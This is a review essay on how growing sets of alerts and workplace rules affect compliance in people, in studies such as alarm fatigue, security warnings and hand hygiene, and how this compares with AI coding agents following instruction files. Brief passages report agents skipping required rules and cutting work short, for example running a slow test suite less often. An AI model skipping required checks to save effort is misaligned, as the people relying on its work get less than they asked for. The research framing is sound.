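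Other studies have found that doctors respond less to alerts over time. In a trial by Embi and Leonard, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital for 18 months after it introduced a new record system. The doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million drug alerts. Their override rates began to rise after a year and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger for doctors who received more alerts.

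Desensitisation is only one possible reason for the increase in the override rate in Seoul, and it should have begun well before the end of the first year. The number of alerts rose at about the same time as the override rate, so overload could also explain the increase. Doctors may also have needed months of experience to learn which alerts they could safely ignore. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so the increase could reflect better judgment.

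### Habituation to security warnings

Computer security warnings are easier to study experimentally because researchers can control what each person sees. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked 102 students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the app store, which the researchers had secretly built, displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos.

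The 55 students whose warning always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among the other 47, whose warning kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Each warning a student had already seen lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the unchanging design and 1.2% with the changing one. Those effects are small, but the average student saw about 70 warnings over three weeks.

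Overload is an unlikely explanation because the daily task stayed the same and involved only about five warnings. Discounting is harder to rule out, because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, and they could have concluded that the warnings didn't signal real danger. But Vance and colleagues point out that this was true of both groups. The 21-point difference between the groups at the end is therefore good evidence of desensitisation, while the 11-point decline in the group with changing warnings could be due to either desensitisation or discounting.

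The researchers also repeatedly showed 15 people the same set of warnings over five days while scanning their brains. Eye movements and brain activity both indicated that attention to the warnings weakened with repetition and partly recovered overnight. Attention declined less for warnings that changed in appearance. Seeing 260 images a day in a scanner is far from normal computer use, but the results show both features that help to identify desensitisation.

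Desensitisation can also spread from one signal to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, they had to dismiss a notification about their score. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any notifications, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. Those who saw it later paid less attention to it and were less likely to heed it, although they had never seen it before.

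The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notifications. Harmless messages can therefore weaken the response to an important one, but mainly when the two look alike. The researchers ruled out tiredness as the cause by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports the same effect in three more experiments, two of them outside the laboratory. Making security warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect.

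### Removing alerts

If extra alerts weaken the response to the others, removing some should strengthen it. Evidence on this is limited, partly because researchers usually test reminders one at a time instead of measuring their combined effect (Backman, Bayliss and colleagues, 2017, *Clinical reminder alert fatigue in healthcare*). A reminder can therefore do well in its own trial even if it makes doctors less likely to follow existing ones.

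A trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text message suggests that sending fewer could help recipients remember them. For each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41%, according to Ancker and colleagues' account of the study by Baseman and colleagues. If people would otherwise remember half of the messages, one more per week would lower the share to about 37%. However, the study measured memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it.

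Ancker and colleagues also cite a before-and-after study by Simpao and colleagues at a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, so the share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. The removal alone could have produced this change, even if pharmacists responded no differently to the remaining alerts. For example, if pharmacists accepted seven of 100 alerts and the hospital then removed 50 that they had always overridden, they would still accept seven of the remaining 50, or 14%. To show a real improvement, researchers would have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the removal.

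Better alarm management can improve responses in other ways. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received a manual on managing them. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. The manual also gave nurses guidance on what to do, so the improvement can't be attributed to fewer alarms.

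## How people treat growing bodies of workplace rules

Hospitals, building firms and railways have been adding written rules for generations. Researchers have studied why the rules accumulate and how staff respond to them, but hardly anyone has varied the number of rules while keeping the work the same. Most of the evidence on compliance shows how consistently people follow a single rule or short procedure as they need to use it more often.

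### Why organisations add rules and rarely remove them

New rules usually follow accidents. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) point out that investigators first ask whether someone broke a rule, and that when an accident happens in an activity with no rules, such as canoeing or hill walking, the common response is to write some. If rules existed and nobody broke them, investigators tend to attribute the accident to a gap in the rules. Hale, Borys and Adams write in *Safety regulation* that regulators then fill the gap, usually with a detailed new rule. Regulators have good reason to do this, because people are more likely to blame them for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily.

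Detailed rules also lead to further rules. Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish goals ("drive safely"), rules about managing risk (assess the dangers before starting a new task) and action rules (wear an approved hard hat on site). Action rules are easy for an inspector to check, but each covers a narrow situation, so an organisation needs more of them. They also have more exceptions, and after an accident an exception often becomes a new rule.

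In 2018, Rae and colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for one result of this growth, the procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do nothing to make work safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises three ways it forms. Several activities may serve the same purpose. An organisation may apply a rule too widely, for example by making office staff follow the protocols for dangerous field work. Or it may turn a simple precaution into a long procedure.

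Safety clutter persists because adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and because incidents keep prompting new tasks while few events prompt a review. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a researcher at Griffith University, calls this a "ratchet effect" in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*. In the organisations Shire's group studied, managers could add a safety activity without evidence that it worked but needed strong evidence to remove one.

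Rules can therefore outlast their purpose. In *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), an article from AIHS, Australia's professional body for safety specialists, a safety coordinator describes a generic policy that is still in force although it no longer matches what staff do. Managers still have some reason to be cautious about removing rules. Researchers note in RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* that removing an activity without evidence can have unintended consequences.

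The growth may eventually slow. *The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) uses Stanford University's written rules to study how an organisation creates, revises and abolishes rules. In a 1998 analysis of university rules, Schulz found that the university added new rules more slowly in areas that already had more of them, probably because existing rules covered many of the problems that came up. According to *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003), reliability and legitimacy favour leaving existing rules alone, while growth and outside change call for revision.

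### Longer rule books and compliance with each rule

A large rule book can lower compliance because people stop consulting it. Hale, Borys and Adams describe this in small firms, where managers who face a large and complex set of regulations tend not to look them up. They assume the regulations match their own common sense and believe they comply until an inspector tells them otherwise.

Large sets of rules often have other faults that discourage compliance. Staff may have had no part in writing them, and some rules may be impractical, in which case workers and their supervisors often bend them together. But these faults would discourage compliance with a short rule book too. Hale, Borys and Adams therefore blame the style and content of regulations more than their number, and they do not estimate how much compliance falls with each added rule.

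Researchers also disagree about what a broken rule means. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing views. In one, rules set fixed limits and managers should suppress violations. In the other, rules are local and changeable, and much of an expert's skill lies in adapting them to the situation. On the second view, a compliance rate counts some good decisions as failures, just as an alert override rate includes correct dismissals.

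Researchers can also use outcomes to judge whether procedures have become too detailed. Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2005), in *Safety climate in health care organizations*, asked 632 people in 46 hospital units about their unit's approach to safety, including how detailed its procedures seemed. Perceived detail had a curvilinear relationship with the number of treatment errors, so the change in errors that was associated with extra detail depended on how much detail there already was.

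This result is only loosely connected to the number of rules. A unit can have just a few very detailed procedures, and staff can make errors while following every one. Units with more difficult patients might have both more errors and more detailed procedures.

### Hand hygiene as care gets busier

Hand hygiene provides much better figures. Hospital staff should clean their hands at set points during care, so an observer can count how often they should do it and how often they do. *Compliance with handwashing in a teaching hospital* (Pittet, Mourouga and Perneger, 1999) reports such counts from Geneva. Trained nurses watched staff in 48 wards for 20 minutes at a time over 14 days. According to *Doctor wash your hands*, a summary of the study, staff did not know which aspects of handwashing the nurses were recording.

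Donnelly reports in *Hand Hygiene in Hospitals* that staff cleaned their hands on 48% of 2,834 occasions that called for it. The rate was 58% when there were fewer than 20 such occasions per hour of care and 37% when there were more than 60.

Busy periods differ from quiet ones in other ways, so Pittet and colleagues adjusted for the type of ward, the staff member's profession, the day of the week and the risk of contamination. Compared with periods of up to 20 occasions an hour, the odds of a miss were 1.3 times as high with 21 to 40 occasions and 2.1 times as high with more than 40. If compliance started at 58%, raising the odds of a miss 2.1 times would lower it to about 40%, so the factors they adjusted for explain little of the drop. Pittet and colleagues caution that an observational study cannot prove that workload caused the drop.

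Staff cleaned their hands more often in busy periods, although they missed a larger share of the occasions that called for it. When there were fewer than 20 occasions per hour of care, compliance was 58%, which works out to at most about 12 cleanings an hour. When there were more than 60, compliance fell to 37%, but that still meant at least 22 cleanings an hour. Staff evidently had no fixed quota, unlike the primary care clinicians, who seemed to accept about the same number of reminders per visit whether they received three or four.

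In a larger study, compliance fell in busy periods partly because the mix of staff changed. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* (Chang, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) analysed 42,349 occasions for hand hygiene that observers recorded in intensive care units in 2005 and 2006. Compliance was about 40% until the workload reached 30 occasions an hour, then fell by about 1% for each further occasion. But nurses' compliance did not change significantly between quiet and busy periods, and doctors' compliance rose. The average fell because doctors complied less than nurses at every workload and accounted for a larger share of the occasions in busy periods.

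After Chang and colleagues adjusted for profession, glove use and isolation precautions, about half of the difference between quiet and busy periods remained. The remaining difference is less than two percentage points, from a starting point of 40%.

Other studies found small effects or none:

- *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments*, published in 2026, covers 12,736 occasions. Compliance was 78.3% overall and fell by 1.3% for every 10% increase in bed occupancy, before adjustment for other factors.
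- Scheithauer, Dangel and colleagues (2013), in *Getting the unexpected*, found no association between workload and hand hygiene on a Swiss blood-disease ward. They counted uses of the hand-rub dispensers, however, and that count could stay level while staff missed a growing share of occasions.
- In the Zanzibar labour wards described in *Behavioural Determinants of Hand Washing and Glove Recontamination before Aseptic Procedures*, staff met the standard of cleanliness on 55% of occasions at the lowest workload and 71% at the highest, though chance could explain this trend.

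None of these hospitals had added a rule, so the studies show how compliance with one rule changes when people have to apply it more often. They suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

### Completing every step of a procedure

Hospitals count a care bundle as complete only if staff carry out every step. In *Contact Precautions More Is Not Necessarily Better*, Dhar, Marchaim and colleagues (2014) made 1,013 observations at 11 teaching hospitals of staff following contact precautions, which are meant to stop bacteria from spreading by touch.

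| Step | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Clean hands before putting on gown and gloves | 37.2% |
| Put on gown | 74.3% |
| Put on gloves | 80.1% |
| Take off gown and gloves | 80.1% |
| Clean hands afterwards | 61.0% |
| All five steps | 28.9% |

Staff put on gloves four times out of five, but they completed all five steps of the procedure only 28.9% of the time. If the misses had been independent, the completion rate would have been the product of the five steps' rates, about 11%, so the misses must have been concentrated in certain visits. Staff cleaned their hands at the start only 37.2% of the time, which capped the rate for the whole procedure. When they did, they went on to complete the other four steps more than three quarters of the time. A hospital that wanted staff to complete the whole procedure more often would gain most by working on that first step.

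Compliance was much lower where more patients needed the precautions. When no more than 20% of patients were in isolation, staff cleaned their hands before gowning 43.6% of the time and completed all five steps 31.5% of the time. When more than 60% were in isolation, the rates were 4.9% and 6.5%. (Those last two figures cannot describe the same observations, because nobody can complete all five steps more often than one of them.)

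Dhar and colleagues conclude that compliance reaches a tipping point when 40% of patients are in isolation. That is more precise than the data allow. The odds of an incomplete procedure were 6.6 times as high when a larger share of patients was in isolation, but the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 37.44. Hospitals with many isolated patients may also have had sicker patients or fewer staff.

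### Deciding which rules to follow

People who cannot or will not follow every rule rarely choose at random which ones to drop. Staff may keep following the quick rules and those that a supervisor checks, but abandon a slow one whose benefit they never see. Average compliance can therefore change little even when compliance with one rule changes a lot.

In some jobs, workers get little feedback about which rules matter. Iszatt White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, studied rule-breaking in road maintenance, where most safety failures have minor results and the harm from noise or vibration may appear only years later.

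Deliberate rule-breaking is also common among people who take safety seriously. *When good workers ignore the rules* cites research by Helmreich and colleagues, who found it in nearly half of day-to-day operations even in the most reliable organisations. It was often caused by the procedures, the training or pressure at work. Workers who broke rules on purpose were two to three times more likely to make unintentional errors, perhaps because the same poor conditions produced both.

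Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) propose an explanation in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort a policy required against its benefits to themselves and the company. The researchers compare a person's willingness to make that effort to a budget. Each rule uses some of it, and people start to skip rules when it runs out.

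If this is right, the effort the rules take matters more than their number. Locking a screen takes a second, so ten rules of that kind may use less of the budget than one that adds ten minutes to every file transfer. A new rule that takes a lot of effort could also lower compliance with an unrelated old one that the employee still remembers. Interviews with 17 people show how employees explain their choices, but they don't measure how much compliance with an existing rule falls when a company adds another.

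Skipping a rule can be the sensible choice. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because following it takes more effort than the protection is worth. For example, users are told to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Herley calculates that if users spent a minute a day on this, their time would be worth about 100 times as much as all phishing losses.

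That calculation averages over all users, and some people have far more to lose than others. It also includes only direct losses. In a workplace, the employee puts in the effort of following a security rule while the company and its customers get most of the benefit, so ignoring the rule can be rational for the employee but bad for everyone else.

Whole organisations make similar choices. Knill, Steinebach and colleagues study public agencies that must carry out a growing number of environmental and social policies, often without a matching increase in staff. Overloaded agencies carry out some duties fully and delay or neglect others, which the researchers call policy triage. Agencies facing similar growth vary widely in how much they triage. Some obtain more resources or have staff willing to absorb the extra work, so a longer list of duties doesn't always lead to neglect.

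### Rules that nobody has time to follow

Some jobs have more guidelines than a person has time to follow, however attentive they are. Porter and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, calculated that an American primary care doctor with 2,500 patients would need 26.7 hours a day to follow national guidelines in full. Preventive care would take 14.1 of those hours, long-term illness 7.2, short-term illness 2.2, and records and messages 3.2.

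A doctor who worked ten hours a day without a break would get through 37% of this work. An audit finding that a doctor omitted most of the recommended advice and tests is therefore weak evidence of whether the doctor forgot them. Reminders can't give the doctor more time, though they can influence which 37% gets done. When Porter and colleagues assumed that nurses, dietitians and other staff would share the work, the doctor's part fell to 9.3 hours a day.

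Each guideline in the calculation may be reasonable on its own. But the people who write a new one have little reason to add up the time the others already take, just as a company adding a security rule may not consider the burden of its existing ones.

Hand hygiene usually takes much less time. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate by Voss and Widmer that 12 intensive care workers would together need four hours of an eight-hour shift to clean their hands whenever required. That is 20 minutes each, or about 4% of their working time. Workers could plausibly find 20 minutes over a whole shift, but the occasions are not evenly spread. Chang and colleagues also cite a study of emergency treatment for injured patients, in which staff had an average of 34 occasions per patient and complied on 7% of them. Staff may be unable to pause 34 times while treating a bleeding patient, even if they have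 time to spare over the whole shift.

Making a rule quicker to follow can therefore improve compliance. *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* (Pittet and colleagues, 2000) describes a campaign at the Geneva hospital that promoted alcohol hand rub at the bedside. Compliance rose from 48% in 1994 to 66% in 1997. The campaign included other measures, so the hand rub may not account for the whole increase.

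### Procedures that improve performance

Adding a procedure can also make work safer. Haynes, Gawande and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Teams paused at set moments to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

A team goes through a checklist at the moment it applies, so nobody has to recall the right item from a long rule book during other work. A checklist may also improve teamwork, because it makes people talk to one another before they start.

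The benefit is less certain when hospitals adopt a checklist because they have to. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths before and after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists, many because the government required hospitals to report on checklist use. The 30-day death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for, or the hospitals may already have been doing most of what it required.

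### Tests of removing rules

If long rule books weaken compliance, shorter ones should strengthen it. The closest thing to a test is *The Impact of Participatory Safety Rules Revision on Incident Rates* (Ranney and Nelson, 2007), a study of American transport companies that had let their workers help rewrite the safety rules. The new rule books separated a few core rules for everyone from rules for particular trades.

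Kansas City Southern, a railway, replaced 742 rules, job aids and training materials with 17 core rules and 660 rules for four trades. The total fell by only 9%, but a member of a train crew now had 110 rules to follow. CSX, another railway, replaced 900 items with 17 core rules and a separate list for each trade, and a barge company replaced 400 with 24 core rules and 101 others. These comparisons exaggerate the reduction because the old counts included material that the new ones left out.

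Managers and union representatives generally said in interviews that compliance had improved. Ranney and Nelson asked for the compliance records to check this but did not get them.

They could obtain accident figures for only three of the carriers, and compared each carrier with the rest of its industry. They found no effect at any carrier when they dated the change from the start of the formal rewriting. Safety executives then suggested an earlier date, when managers had begun to prepare for the revision by building trust with workers. With that date, Kansas City Southern's accident rate improved relative to other railways, though the evidence was fairly weak (*p* = 0.07). CSX showed no clear benefit, and the barge company showed none.

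The earlier date makes it harder to credit the shorter rule book, because Kansas City Southern's improvement seems to have begun while the old rules were still in force. Better relations between managers and workers are at least as plausible a cause. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare carriers that shortened their rules without the preparations to carriers that made the preparations but kept their old rules. Ranney and Nelson also chose the earlier date after seeing the first results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

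Hospitals have run a more rigorous test of removing a single rule. *Limiting the Spread of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria in Low-to-Middle-Income Countries* describes a randomised trial in 20 departments of four European hospitals. The trial compared standard precautions alone with standard precautions plus contact precautions for patients carrying certain antibiotic-resistant gut bacteria. Adding contact precautions did not reduce the number of patients who acquired the bacteria.

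Dropping a precaution like this would save a lot of time. *Discontinuing contact precautions for COVID-19* cites an estimate that staff at two Californian hospitals spent 45,277 hours a year putting on and taking off gowns. Staff also visited patients under contact precautions 2.78 times an hour, compared with 4.37 for other patients. Many American hospitals have stopped requiring the precautions for two common kinds of resistant bacteria. But the European trial measured how many patients acquired the bacteria, so it doesn't show whether staff who no longer had to wear a gown became more careful about cleaning their hands.

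## Where the comparison between people and AI agents holds

A nurse who misses an alarm and an agent that skips a rule both fail to act on something they received, but the reasons may differ. The table compares the evidence on seven possible causes.

| Cause | Evidence in people | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Strong for things heard once | Found in older models; recent ones outperform people |
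| Interference between similar items | Yes, in memory tests | Yes, in memory tests |
| Discounting of irrelevant signals | Fits responses to alarms, but so do other causes | Weak: longer rule files made no detectable difference |
| Desensitisation | Yes, in experiments with security warnings | Compliance falls within some sessions, for unclear reasons |
| Effort and motive | Yes, mainly from interviews | Ambiguous |
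| Conflict between rules | Indirect: staff bend rules that don't suit the work | Yes, in tests of contradictory instructions |
| Plain impossibility | Yes: some guidelines need more hours than a day has | Yes: no text can satisfy some combinations |

The direct evidence on capacity comes from memory tests that psychologists designed for people. Researchers have since given several of them to language models.

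### How much people can hold in mind

People can repeat about seven unrelated items after hearing them once, according to *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956). The number ranges from about nine for binary digits to about five for one-syllable words. Miller proposed that the limit applies to chunks, familiar units that a person remembers as one item. Someone learning Morse code first hears each dot and dash separately, but with practice hears letters, then words and phrases. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised translating binary digits into larger numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

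Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the real limit at three to five chunks and described Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. People can raise their scores by silently repeating items. When Chen and Cowan prevented this, people recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a well-learned pair (*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*). Visual spans also vary, and people can hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes, according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*.

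Researchers measure memory for instructions in a similar way. In *Following instructions from working memory*, 60 children, aged almost nine on average, had to recall sequences such as "Touch the red ruler and then pick up the yellow folder". The sequences began with one action and grew to at most six, and the test ended when a child made three mistakes at the same length. In *Following instructions in a virtual school*, children with better verbal working memory carried out longer sequences of spoken instructions, but their visual and spatial memory made no difference.

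How people receive and use instructions also affects how well they remember them. They remember short sequences better after a demonstration than after a spoken description, and adding speech to the demonstration does not help (*The influence of input and output modality on following instructions*). *Translating words into actions in working memory* (Li, Allen and colleagues, 2022) found in five experiments that people recalled instructions better by carrying them out than by repeating them aloud. The advantage shrank when they had to make other movements at the same time, perhaps because they had been planning the actions as they listened.

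Short-term memory limits, such as the limit of seven items, apply to material that a person has just received and can't look back at. A nurse who knows a hundred hospital rules keeps them in long-term memory and needs only the relevant one in mind at any moment. We therefore can't use the seven-item limit to estimate how many standing rules a person can follow.

### Memory tests for language models

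In an n-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo with *n* set to 1, 2 and 3. They scored it with a measure of sensitivity,

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true matches that the participant reports, *F* is the share of non-matches wrongly reported as matches, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. A participant who reports 69% of matches and wrongly reports 31% of non-matches scores about 1.

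The researchers defined a model's capacity as the *n* at which its *d′* falls to about 1. For GPT-3.5, this was around 3 in most versions of the letter test, and people's scores also drop markedly at 3. GPT-4 did much better, but the researchers didn't test it beyond 3 because of the cost. Six small open models did much worse than GPT-3.5.

Some low scores came from models doing the wrong task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models write out the earlier letter before deciding whether it matched. In the 2-back test, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time because it almost always gave the letter one place back. GPT-3.5 was right 51% of the time and belonged to a middle group that tended to start correctly and then drift towards the easier task. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time in the 2-back test. In the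 10-back test it was right 57% of the time, or 72% after seeing worked examples of the easier versions, so a limit of 3 is not a general property of language models.

Newer models do even better. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on all ten, including n-back tests up to 3-back. Every model could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88.

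Models do worse when they have to change what they remember than when they only have to repeat it. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that six open models from 2024 could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, but their accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranged from zero to 83%. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 leading models. However, Wang and Tomlin's group found near-perfect scores even for reversing digits, so the result may depend on list length or on how the models had to answer.

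*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models the starting scores of three players and a list of gains, losses and transfers, then asked for one player's final score. With three to seven changes, the models were right 31.7% of the time when they had to reply with only a number, and 88.0% of the time when told to work step by step and put the answer last. The step-by-step condition also had a larger output limit, but most of the gain came from the instructions. An agent can usually write down its steps, so tests that forbid this probably understate its capacity in ordinary work.

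### Interference and the problem with similar curves

Miller warned against assuming that similar limits have the same cause. People can sort tones or other simple stimuli into about seven categories, remember about seven items and count about six dots at a glance. But the amount of information limits how well they sort stimuli, while the number of chunks limits how much they remember. Since two human limits of about seven can have different causes, similar scores from a person and a language model are weak evidence of a shared cause.

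Models and people can also make different errors when their scores are similar. Wang and Tomlin's group told models to imitate people with limited memory, which brought some models' digit-span scores closer to people's. But 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The researchers also built a version that could store only four summaries. After one wrong digit, it got the next digit wrong 94% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

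An earlier study of very small models attributed the n-back limit to attention that spread over neighbouring letters. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested this explanation in 15 open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. When these models missed a match, the attention heads most important to the task usually attended to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of misses, depending on *n*.

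Gong then changed how the models processed the letters. Sharpening their attention raised *d′* by a median of only 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters appeared in the other positions raised it by 0.60. The models had found the right letter, but information about the others interfered with the decision. This suggests that making a rule more prominent may not be enough if similar rules interfere with it, though letters in a stream resemble one another far more than most rules do.

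The way language models are built does not make this interference inevitable. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only two layers to solve such memory tasks perfectly, though a varied set of existing language models showed interference. Both Xiong's group and Gong see a resemblance to theories in which people's memories compete at the moment of use. But Gong points out that a person's answers alone cannot show whether they retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one. The resemblance is therefore to a theory, and researchers have not observed the same process in both people and language models.

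People and models also differ in whether older or newer information is harder to recall. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models with conflicting information in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* and found that older information interfered with newer information more than the reverse. They describe this as the opposite of the usual human pattern. An agent may therefore be especially likely to keep using an old rule after its owner adds a replacement, which is a good reason to delete the old one.

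### Fatigue, habit and rereading

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while people use it. An agent that received a thousand useless alerts yesterday starts a fresh session today in the same state as one that received none, so it can't become desensitised from day to day as the students who saw repeated security warnings did. Stored memories are an exception, because a note like "these alerts are usually harmless" could change how the agent responds to the next one. A developer could also train a new model on records of old sessions.

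An agent can form something like a bad habit within a session. Hu and Lewis gave Gemma 2 27B the instructions for a 2-back or 3-back test but filled in its first answers as if it had been doing the 1-back test. The more of these wrong answers the model saw, the more likely it was to continue with the 1-back test. An agent that has skipped a rule several times might copy its own mistakes in the same way. This could contribute to the decline in compliance that McMillan saw as agents wrote more functions. If so, removing the unmarked functions from the context should restore compliance, whereas a person needs time to recover from desensitisation.

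Practice helps people but can't help a model with fixed weights. A driver who has fastened a seat belt thousands of times no longer has to remember the rule. Long practice similarly let Smith translate binary digits without thinking about each translation, which would have meant missing the digits that followed. An agent reads its rule about running the tests as if for the first time in every session. The closest thing it has to a habit is behavior learned in training, and Chen found that norms learned this way survived compaction much better than arbitrary company rules.

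An agent can consult its whole list of instructions at every step, which few workers could do. But having the text available does not ensure that the model uses it. In Hou's test, the full list of changes stayed in the context, yet the models usually gave the wrong total when they could not write out their steps.

### Ignoring rules and saving effort

People learn from experience to discount warnings. A nurse learns over many shifts that a monitor's alarms are usually false, but an agent in a fresh session has no record of how often its rules mattered. It could still infer from the text of an instruction file that most of the file concerns tasks other than the current one.

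Some older models had the opposite problem and could not ignore irrelevant material. An earlier version of the digit-span study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), includes a test in which the participant responds only to the middle letter of a string such as "BBCBB". The six models were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one. When the surrounding letters called for the other response, accuracy fell to 40–60%, no better than guessing, compared with 93–96% for people. The models may have had trouble identifying the middle letter. The 2026 version of the study found that models that reason before answering did better on this test.

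Effort is the hardest cause to compare between people and models. People tell interviewers that a security rule takes too long to follow, and the idea of a compliance budget is based on such accounts. Models may also cut work short. o4-mini spent less time on reports with the longest lists of required words, and Claude ran a slow test suite less often when a rule file included a warning about it.

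Neither result shows that a model skips rules to save effort. Training that rewarded short answers could explain the first, and in the second, the agent may have treated the warning as advice. A better test would require an agent to run a check before each commit and tell it that the check takes either five seconds or 20 minutes. If the agent skipped the slow check more often, and both checks returned the same text, extra reading or difficulty could not explain the difference. Even then, the result would show a tendency to avoid slow steps, which need not involve anything like a person's reluctance.

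### One relevant rule among many irrelevant ones

Suppose a hospital requires staff to check a patient's allergy record before ordering a new drug. A manager then adds 39 rules about parking, uniforms and visitors' badges, and gives the full list to a new nurse and to an agent that prepares drug orders. The effect on how often each of them checks the record would depend on which of the causes applies.

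| Cause | Nurse | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Large loss if the nurse hears the list once; little if the rule is well learned | Little or no loss with a list this short |
| Interference | Little loss, since the added rules are unlike the allergy rule | Little loss, for the same reason |
| Discounting | Loss grows as the nurse finds that few of the rules matter | Loss if the text or earlier work makes the list seem irrelevant |
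| Desensitisation | Loss grows with repeated exposure to the list | No growing loss across fresh sessions without stored memories |
| Effort | Loss if following the other rules uses up the nurse's willingness | Loss only if the model tends to cut work short |
| Conflict or impossibility | No loss | No loss |

McMillan's result with longer rule files suggests that the agent would lose little. But not all the rules in those files were irrelevant, and an experiment could separate the causes more cleanly.

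Some participants would receive the allergy rule alone, and others would receive it with 39 unrelated rules. A third group would receive it with a long list of similar rules that never apply, such as checking the allergy record before ordering a meal for a visitor. If only the similar rules lowered compliance, interference would be the likely cause. If both long lists lowered it equally, capacity or discounting would be more plausible.

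The researchers could separate discounting from a simple capacity limit by giving everyone the same 40 rules and varying only the practice tasks. One group's tasks would call for many of the rules, and the other's for almost none. Discounting predicts that the second group will then check the allergy record less often, while a simple capacity limit predicts no difference. With agents, the researchers could also clear the practice tasks from the context and repeat the final task, which should remove any effect of the practice.

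To test for desensitisation, researchers would need to repeat the exposure over several weeks and change the list's appearance partway through. A nurse who had become desensitised should start checking more often after the change. An agent without stored memories should do as well on the last day as on the first, unless the developer replaces the model.

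## What restores compliance without dropping needed rules

When an agent keeps skipping a needed rule, deleting other rules helps only if they were causing the problem. McMillan's agent followed its marker rule about as often in a 500-line file as in a 25-line one, so deletion alone may change little. The agent's owner can also load rules only when they apply, repeat a rule just before the agent needs it, have a program check compliance, or train the model to follow more rules at once.

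### Pruning

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built a product of about a million lines of code entirely with Codex. The team first put its instructions in one big AGENTS.md file. According to Lopopolo, the file crowded out the task and the code, so agents missed key constraints or pursued the wrong ones. The rules also went out of date, and agents could not tell which still held. The team replaced the file with one of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of longer documents. Programs check that these documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for outdated ones and proposes corrections.

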